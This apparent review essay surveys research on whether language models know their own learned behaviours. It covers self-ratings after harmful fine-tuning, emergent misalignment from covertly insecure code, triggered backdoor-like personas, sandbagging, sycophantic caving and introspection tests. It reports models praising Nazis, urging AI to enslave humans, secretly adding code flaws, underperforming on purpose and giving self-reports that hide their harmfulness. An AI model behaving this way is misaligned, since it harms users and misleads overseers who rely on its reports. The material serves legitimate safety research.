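The full-size GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful when its behaviour worsened and less harmful when it improved. The retraining used the same questions and coding tasks, so it also served as a control, showing that fine-tuning on trivia or code does not by itself make GPT-4.1 call itself harmful. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79.

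The smaller models fit this pattern less well. After retraining on correct trivia, nano's replies still scored 0.60 for harmfulness, but its self-rating had dropped to 0.17, so someone relying on the self-rating would have thought the retraining had worked. Mini's replies became less harmful after it trained on secure code, yet its self-rating rose slightly.

The trivia results may also have a simpler explanation. These models had learned to answer questions incorrectly, so a model that would normally call itself harmless might answer "harmful" just because that is the wrong answer. The insecure-code models were not trained to give wrong answers, and they still rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did, though mini and nano changed much less than the trivia models. Vaugrante and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning on bad data may teach a model to call itself misaligned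 as one more learned behaviour, without any self-examination.

### Harmful models that call themselves safe

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, on six kinds of bad data. They then gave each resulting model 150 pairs of descriptions and asked which description in each pair it more closely resembled, that of a responsible AI system or that of a harmful one.

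Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports chose the harmful system 96–100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the responsible system every time. Yet these last three models gave at least one harmful reply in ten tries to 65%, 92% and 97% of 350 questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

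The models also had to pick their own reply from a pair in which the other reply took the opposite stance. The insecure-code model chose its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model chose its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but tended not to when it was harmless. Each model seems to have chosen the reply that matched its description of itself, whether or not it had written that reply.

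The three models that identified as responsible scored 0.28–0.41 for misalignment on direct self-ratings, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. So their self-descriptions had changed somewhat, and the result depended on how the researchers asked. This dependence may also explain why the insecure-code models of Bozoukov and colleagues did so well. A model could report that its code is insecure and still identify as a responsible AI, especially as the descriptions of a responsible AI covered topics such as stereotypes and harmful advice rather than code.

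### Open questions and forbidden words

A question such as "risk or safety?" supplies the right answer as one of two options. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to have a wide range of habits, such as always choosing the cheapest home or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then asked the models broader questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts. The models described their habits less than 10% of the time, and those with 14 billion weights did no better than those with 0.6 billion.

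These results are close to what the second prediction implies, but the models did contain the information. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter across many fine-tuned models to make each one describe its own habit. They then attached it to models with habits that were not in its training data, and the 14-billion-weight models described their habits 77% of the time. Because the adapter was the same for every model, the differences between descriptions had to come from the fine-tuned models. Even adding one fixed vector in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions.

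The adapter also made models report habits they did not have. It led two models built to hide their abilities to mention deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses, but comparable models that did not underperform also mentioned it in 16% of theirs. Shenoy and colleagues claim only that the adapter draws out information that models already hold and rarely report, not that it makes them introspect.

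Some behaviours may be especially hard for a model to describe because of how it learned them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, and another from a reward for leaving them out. When asked what they would cook with, both versions avoided all five in about 90% of 100 new dishes, up from 4% before this training. But when they were asked which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the average number of the five that they named fell from only 0.48 to 0.16 and 0.07, respectively.

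This test was unusually demanding because the model had to write "garlic" to report that it avoids garlic, and training had taught it to leave that word out. The reward for leaving it out applied even in sentences about other cooks. Still, Agarwal added 20 examples of the model naming the banned ingredients, about 2% of the training data, and this did not restore its ability to list them.

### A general notion of risk

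A model fine-tuned to make risky choices may not need self-knowledge to describe itself as risk-seeking. Fine-tuning could strengthen a general concept of risk wherever the model uses it, which would lead the model both to take gambles and to complete "I am" with "risk-seeking".

The best evidence for this reading comes from Wang and colleagues, who examined what a one-layer adapter added to the model at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 40 additions lay along the same line. For a model trained to choose safely, the ten words this direction favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet".

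By contrast, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes from the same line of work that models could not describe their learned tendencies without privileged access to their own internals. Lindsey notes that a model can describe a taste for risk even when it acquired that taste only through an added vector, and takes this as a sign that the model detects something about its own state. But a vector that represents risk would make "risk-seeking" a more likely answer whether or not the model had detected the vector, so the experiment can't settle the disagreement.

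A fairer test needs a behaviour that no single familiar notion could capture. Plunkett and colleagues built one by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, often with the names of well-known characters, and had each choose repeatedly between two options that differed in five respects. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in ceiling height, floor area and so on. If option o scores o_i on attribute i, the decision-maker picks the option with the larger value of

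Σ_i ω_i o_i

where each weight ω_i is a random number between −100 and 100. The training data contained 50 choices by each decision-maker and none of the weights. Common sense was of no use, since Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the mini version. Without fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models' reports were far from exact, as a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation. But a general push towards "risky" or "harmful" could not have produced this correlation across 500 unrelated numbers.

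This rules out the simplest version of the general-notion reading as a full explanation, except for risk, where a single notion would be enough. It also makes the test less about the model itself, because the prompts told the model to imagine being Macbeth. The model may have learned facts about Macbeth in much the same way that GPT-3.5 learned what an unnamed function computes. Plunkett and colleagues took no position on whether their models were introspecting.

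Weckauff and colleagues offer weaker evidence against a single shared notion of harm. Inside each of their models, the direction separating harmful from harmless replies was almost perpendicular to the direction separating self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. If one notion of harm were behind both, the two directions should have been closer together. However, the researchers call this analysis preliminary, and they measured the directions on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

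They prefer the explanation that fine-tuning on bad advice may lead a model to take on the character of a malicious assistant, which would naturally describe itself as malicious. The model would not have to inspect anything to give that answer. This fits the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, but it does not explain why those trained on code, law and security identified as responsible even though they behaved just as badly in most cases.

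### The model itself or AI assistants in general

A model could also describe itself correctly by describing AI assistants, or people, in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on behaviour they had not trained into the models, such as giving way to a user who disputes a correct answer. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked how often it would behave in a given way. These estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.24. The same models' estimates for "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35.

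A correct self-description must be compared with other answers before it can count as self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar recommend checking whether a question about AI in general would produce an equally good answer, and whether other models' answers fit the target just as well. Most of the positive correlations in their study failed at least one of their checks.

General knowledge of AI assistants can't by itself explain the fine-tuning results. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to gamble, its description of itself changed, although text about assistants had not. A bias towards flattering answers doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 began to call itself harmful, either. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves rather than about AI in general.

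Fine-tuning might, however, change what a model says about everyone. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model in Agarwal's recipe experiment included at least one of the five banned ingredients in 93% of dishes before training, 36% after training on edited recipes, and 14% after training with the reward. A model that leaves the banned ingredients out of everyone's cooking has not learned a fact about itself, even if it describes its own cooking accurately.

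Agarwal then tried to teach the difference directly, with a new reward that favoured leaving the ingredients out when the question was about the model and including them when it was about a chef. The model ended up including them in almost every answer. This was one small model with one type of reward, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. But it shows why these experiments should include questions about other people. Bozoukov and colleagues' sample questions are all about the model itself, so we can't tell from their scores whether a risk vector would also lead the model to call other people risk-seeking.

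Song and colleagues add a stricter test, which compares a model with a near-identical one, such as a copy that differs only in its random starting weights. This is more informative than a comparison with a very different model, where a model's answers will usually fit its own behaviour better simply because the two behave differently. In tests of 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. These tests covered knowledge of language, not fine-tuned habits, but the same comparison would work for both.

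For risky choices, one could train one copy of a model to gamble and another to play safe, then ask each about itself, the other copy and people in general. If fine-tuning had only strengthened a notion of risk, the gambling copy should tend to call everyone risk-seeking. If fine-tuning had changed the model's picture of AI assistants, the gambling copy should call itself and the other copy risk-seeking, but not people. If it called only itself risk-seeking, that would be much better evidence of self-knowledge. It still would not prove introspection, because fine-tuning might attach "risk-seeking" to the model's idea of itself in the same way that it attached "Paris" to City 50337.

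## Identities and characters inferred from narrow training data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of example can change its behavior broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, outdated bird names, or details of one man's life. The models behaved like a particular character even on questions unrelated to this data. The latent fact in these experiments is who or what the assistant is.

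In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an 80,000 Hours interview by Qureshi (2026), Evans explained that a pretrained model can imitate all kinds of writers. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant, and further training can change that character.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues found the first of these effects by accident. They had trained models to write insecure code for their work on self-description, and the models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. When the researchers checked whether this was true, they discovered the general bad behaviour called emergent misalignment, which they reported in February 2025.

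The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a reply with a security flaw. The user seemed to be a beginner who wanted something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and nothing in the data pointed out the flaw. When the researchers asked the model open questions, such as what it thought about humans and AIs, some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

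Evans (2025) described two controls in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code showed practically none when the user in the training data had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. Models learned to write insecure code whether or not the training data included these requests, so this skill alone can't explain the harmful answers. The two insecure-code datasets implied different things about the assistant, since secretly adding a flaw to a beginner's program is malicious and supplying one to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

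Fine-tuning on insecure code had not simply removed the model's safeguards either. The model still refused most harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests answered the open questions quite differently.

The control with requested code turned out to be less clean than it first looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and put eight open questions to it, both plainly and in a form that resembled the training prompts. They also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

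| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Plain questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For the first two rows, the altered prompt described the user as preparing a class and having legitimate purposes. For the other two, it included a request for the answer as Python text. GPT-4o clearly showed the effect with the mixtures but not with requested code.

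The trigger can also be a topic. In another dataset, recipes included a poisonous ingredient only if they also included fish. When a fifth of the recipes contained both, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

### Where the effect is weak or missing

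Weaker models trained on the insecure code changed less. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gave more than GPT-4o. Evans suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that a model has to understand why the behaviour is bad, which requires it to recognise that the code is flawed and that the user didn't ask for the flaw and may be harmed by it.

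Other datasets do affect weaker models. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time in one group's tests. Training on terrible taste in films, food and music had a much smaller effect, and Evans was unsure whether to call it misalignment. Results also vary between training runs on the same data.

The form of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code to complete. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and training on just 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to remove it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid improvement largely disappeared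 once the researchers matched the lengths.

### Old bird names and ninety facts about one man

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) used training data that contained no bad behaviour. One dataset had about 200 examples in which the user asked for the name of a bird and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name that has since been replaced. After training, the model acted in many ways as if it lived in that century. When asked about a recent invention, it might mention the electric telegraph. It sometimes wrote in a period style and expressed the period's views about women.

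Evans said the team also found this effect by accident, and that it is not fully reliable. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the original experiments found a broad nineteenth-century character in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open model, and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

One old name is weak evidence about the century, since a modern birdwatcher might use it, but every example contains something old-fashioned, so a reader could suspect the right answer from a single one. That was much harder in the other main experiment.

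For that experiment, the researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. Asked for a favourite composer, for example, the assistant named Wagner. No answer mentioned Hitler, and the researchers left out politics. Each answer alone fits many people, but only Hitler fits them all. The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, named Hitler's mother as its own, and talked about expanding Germany's territory.

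This is inference across documents, as with the unknown city. If each fact were true of one person in ten, independently of the others, n facts would fit 10⁻ⁿ of all people, so about 11 would single out one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Real facts overlap, and some fit more than one person in ten, so more would be needed in practice, but 90 is well above 11. About 70 were enough in one variation, and Evans guessed that fewer would work. Each fact was in a separate training example, so the model had to combine them to identify the person. It could have lowered its loss just as well by memorising the 90 answers, but its replies about its name and politics, which the data did not cover, show that it did more than memorise.

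Hitler is an easy identity for a model to infer, because pretraining text contains a huge amount about him. The team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones that people have written far less about.

In another version, the 90 facts made up only 3% of the data, alongside 3,000 ordinary examples, and all the Hitler questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when a question asked for that format, GPT-4.1 models trained this way said they were Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 11% of the time. Without the format, the models behaved normally.

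Dubiński and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, to give the model another explanation for the odd answers. In nine of ten models, this suppressed the Hitler identity when the test prompt contained no such instruction. When the prompt did contain the instruction, the models named themselves as Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the identity back in a substantial share of answers.

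The experiments on filtered training data found little sign that models rebuild what a filter removes. The risk here is different, because none of the 90 examples contains anything that a filter checking one example at a time should remove.

### The simplicity explanation

Why would a model become generally malicious when it could learn to be malicious only about code? The usual answer is that a generally bad character fits the data more easily than a narrowly bad one. Evans put this in terms of how probable each character is to begin with, which we can write as

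log P(c | D) = log P(c) + Σ_i log P(d_i | c) + constant

Here c is a possible character for the assistant and D is the set of training examples d_i. An assistant that is malicious in everything and one that is malicious only when it writes Python would be about equally likely to produce the 6,000 replies. The sum is then about the same for both, so the more probable character is the one with the higher P(c). That is the assistant that is malicious in everything, because pretraining text has many villains and hardly anyone who is honest and kind except when programming.

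The same formula accounts for the controls. When the user asks for insecure code, an ordinary helpful assistant would also write it, so the examples are not evidence against that character. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data gives evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but not against one who is malicious only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this pattern. However, the formula is only a way to think about training, and gradient descent does not compute it.

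Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence inside the models in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with a similar internal representation of general misalignment, and that this broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

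If the broad solution has the lower loss, then training did favour the broad change, but it did so because of how the pretrained model already represents characters.

An early rival explanation, proposed by Colin Fraser on social media, was that fine-tuning had reversed what OpenAI taught the model with human feedback. Fraser suggested repeating the experiment on a model without such training. Two months later, Evans reported that models that had only been pretrained also became misaligned, and more so than chat models when the researchers tested both the same way. The effect therefore does not require training with human feedback.

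Li and colleagues dispute that there is one general bad character. In an Olmo model, the internal directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Fine-tuned models were also less harmful on prompts further from their training data, a pattern not seen in models that were only instructed to be evil. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a complete change of character, but it is consistent with a character that appears more readily in contexts similar to the training data.

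Evans was cautious about the simplicity explanation. "We don't have a full explanation of exactly why this happens," he said in the 80,000 Hours interview, noting that neural networks can in general learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours. The simplicity explanation also does little to account for why only some models change, or why the same model can answer a question helpfully one time and maliciously the next.

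### What researchers expected

We have better evidence of what researchers expected for emergent misalignment than for any of the earlier results. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Evans's explanation that respondents read a long list of possible results, including the real ones and other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a second research group, also says the survey showed that the effect was highly unexpected.

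This survey is clearly better evidence than Evans's earlier informal poll about cities and coins. Respondents did not know which outcomes were real, so hindsight could not affect their judgments. The evidence is still limited, because Evans later called it "a little survey" and neither his announcement nor the interview includes the number of respondents or their ratings. A rating of surprise is also not a probability. Someone might have expected bad behaviour to spread somewhat beyond code and still have been astonished by praise for Hitler.

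When a commenter on Twitter soon called the result straightforward, Evans could point to the survey, which showed that researchers had not expected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would not have predicted it. Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but said the result still surprised him. Evans knew of no theory that had implied the result.

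At least one forecast from those days proved correct. The pseudonymous commenter Janus expected stronger models to show more misalignment, and within two months GPT-4.1 did. The forecast was partly an extrapolation, since the original experiments had already found less misalignment in weaker models.

### Forecasts made with the earlier results in hand

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested a prediction based on this research. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 98 examples in which the assistant named a favourite sports team from a coastal US state, and another copy on 99 examples with teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, and registered nine questions in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9.

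The prediction failed. Both models moved away from the original's opinions in similar ways, without a clear political direction. For instance, both became more favourable to the right to bear arms, and both supported abortion. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always answered 9.

Some of this may be noise. When Terry asked the southern model to explain its answer of 1 on gay marriage, it once replied that the answer should have been a 9. The models may also have changed only because they had learned to state opinions, which the original model avoided. Or the data may not have described a believable person, since the assistant had 99 favourites and a fan of Southern teams has one or two.

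Similar expectations were more accurate when the training data was richer. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with measured, factually defensible answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. A hundred conversations about music had a similar effect when the assistant sounded like a conservative country fan or a progressive listener to pop and indie. The exceptions included answers meant to be balanced, which moved the model to the right, and a snobbish love of classical music, which made it more left-wing on the environment.

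The two studies used different models and different data, so they don't show which of these caused their results to differ. But Graham and colleagues found a way to predict which direction fine-tuning would shift the model's answers, using little compute. When they put five training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, though not as far.

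Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable too. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was to its activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of prompts, at the layer where the method worked best. The datasets were already known to cause misalignment, so the method predicts which prompts will draw harmful answers, not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

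In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to read fine-tuning data and give the probability that a particular failure would become more common in the trained model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattering the user. The failure became more common in only about 22% of the test cases, so the researchers also scored forecasters on a balanced set where guessing would be right half the time. On that set, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

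A more structured method reached 69.7%. An AI auditor rated how strongly and how broadly each dataset pushed a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined those ratings with the target model's behaviour before training and with how often each failure had appeared in earlier experiments. This statistical model relied almost entirely on the breadth rating. When the target models predicted how the training would affect them, they ranked the cases worse than chance.

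## Models that predict their own behaviour

In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own answer to a particular question, or how often it will behave in some way, and researchers score the forecast against what it does. This is harder than naming a single trait, as a model does when it calls itself risk-seeking. The argument behind the second prediction applies here at least as strongly.

Models given special training can predict simple properties of their own short answers better than other models can predict them. When models without this training forecast how often they will misbehave, their forecasts mostly describe AI assistants in general.

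### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt and asked them to predict a property of their answer, such as its second character. They asked for a property because a model could predict the whole answer just by responding to the prompt. The models had to make the prediction without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to see what the model answered.

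Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new datasets with the same kinds of property. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The records alone could explain that improvement, since 30,000 examples reveal a lot about how a model tends to answer. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same records. If the records were the full explanation, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model predicted its own.

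| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both rows. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point.

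Researchers call this kind of advantage privileged access, meaning the model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) similarly requires a model to report on its own state better than another model with the same external information.

Another result is hard to explain by memorisation. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also learned something about the probabilities of other answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task like this, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own answers, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's answers.

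In the other experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts, though the new data contained no examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

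Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first compute internally that it would output "Fuji" and then extract the "u". Self-prediction would then be a two-hop question, with the model's own next word as the first hop.

Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. A model can compute its next word in a single forward pass, but it probably can't compute a whole story that way.

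Models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves on a question closer to safety, whether a model would abandon its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so predicting a model well doesn't require privileged access. Training models to predict themselves didn't consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

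### Comparing a model with its near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict its own behaviour better than the other could, even without privileged access. Song and colleagues controlled for such differences by measuring how similar each pair of models was, and their tests included near-identical copies of a model.

In their grammar experiment, they compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model favours. The direct measure is the difference in the probabilities the model gives the sentences:

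D_A = log P_A(sentence 1) − log P_A(sentence 2)

The other, M_A, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies. If model A can consult its own probabilities, M_A should match D_A more closely than it matches D_B, the direct measure for another model B. But some of that match would arise from similarity alone, since a model is always most similar to itself. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

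r(M_A, D_B) = a + b · r(D_A, D_B) + c · [A = B]

where r is a correlation across sentence pairs and the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make c positive. Song and colleagues found no such effect, and the match within a model was if anything slightly weaker than its similarity to itself predicted. The correlations between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, although the models usually chose the grammatical sentence under both. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result even with nonsense text, where there was no right answer for all the models to agree on.

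These findings do not directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. Song and colleagues give two possible reasons for the different results. They did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity when they compared Llama with GPT-4o. The test with changed behaviour comes closer to controlling for similarity because it compares GPT-4o with a slightly earlier version of itself, though only on prompts where the two versions answered differently.

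Later comparisons between models have mostly found that a model has no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage, and finds that the explaining model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

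The main exception is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when those models were stronger. However, the outside models came from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

### Detecting an injected thought

Researchers can rule out outside information by changing a model's internal activity without changing its input text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded Claude's internal activity on text that expressed a concept, subtracted its activity on a control text, and added the difference to its activity during a later conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and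 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so they could not have inferred the injection from their own words. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

The experiment set off a dispute in 2026 about what such reports show. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated it on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections in its coherent replies, but it did not name the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. In 30 runs without an injection, it never reported one. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably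 identify it.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models detect injections specifically. The researchers added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often called this an injection too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test does not establish introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

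*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents evidence that models do not directly translate an injected disturbance into a report of where it occurred, but allows that anomaly detection could be the first stage. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help fine-tuned models report ordinary signals in their own activity. It leaves open whether models have privileged access without such fine-tuning.

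The latest paper, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of these tests are easier than they look. The researchers disturbed a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. With the best settings, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 was right 89.6% of the time after pretraining. But a simple classifier applied to the activity of an untrained network with random weights picked the right sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model could locate one without much access to the rest of its computation.

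Even a model that could detect its internal states perfectly would not know from that alone how it behaves. How often it gives in to a mistaken user, whether on one question in ten or one in two, is a rate across many conversations, and no single internal state necessarily contains that rate.

### Forecasting behaviour across nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar tested models' knowledge of such rates in September 2026. Their nine evaluations measured behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, misusing tools, and willingness to give a wrong answer that earned more points. The twelve entries came from six labs and included three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without.

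Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of how often models give in to users, each condition is an academic subject, such as law. The model answers questions on the subject, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model separately forecasts this rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates, so a model can score well even if all its forecasts are too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects where it gives in more often. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject and received no credit.

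| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about it, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
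| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answers about themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Comparison with the 0.35 puts the individual model at a slight disadvantage, since an average of many forecasts is usually steadier than a single one. A fairer comparison scores each model's forecasts against every model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

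#### Noise and the lack of anything to know

Even a perfect forecaster would not score 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. Suppose a model's true rates of caving average 0.3 and vary across subjects with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that researchers measure each rate on 20 questions. Chance adds a variance of roughly 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105 to the true variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The best correlation a forecaster could expect is then about

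√(0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0105)) ≈ 0.83

Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation, and dropped combinations where it was below about 0.71. The median forecast with the exact items reached only 27% of its ceiling, so noisy measurement doesn't explain the low scores.

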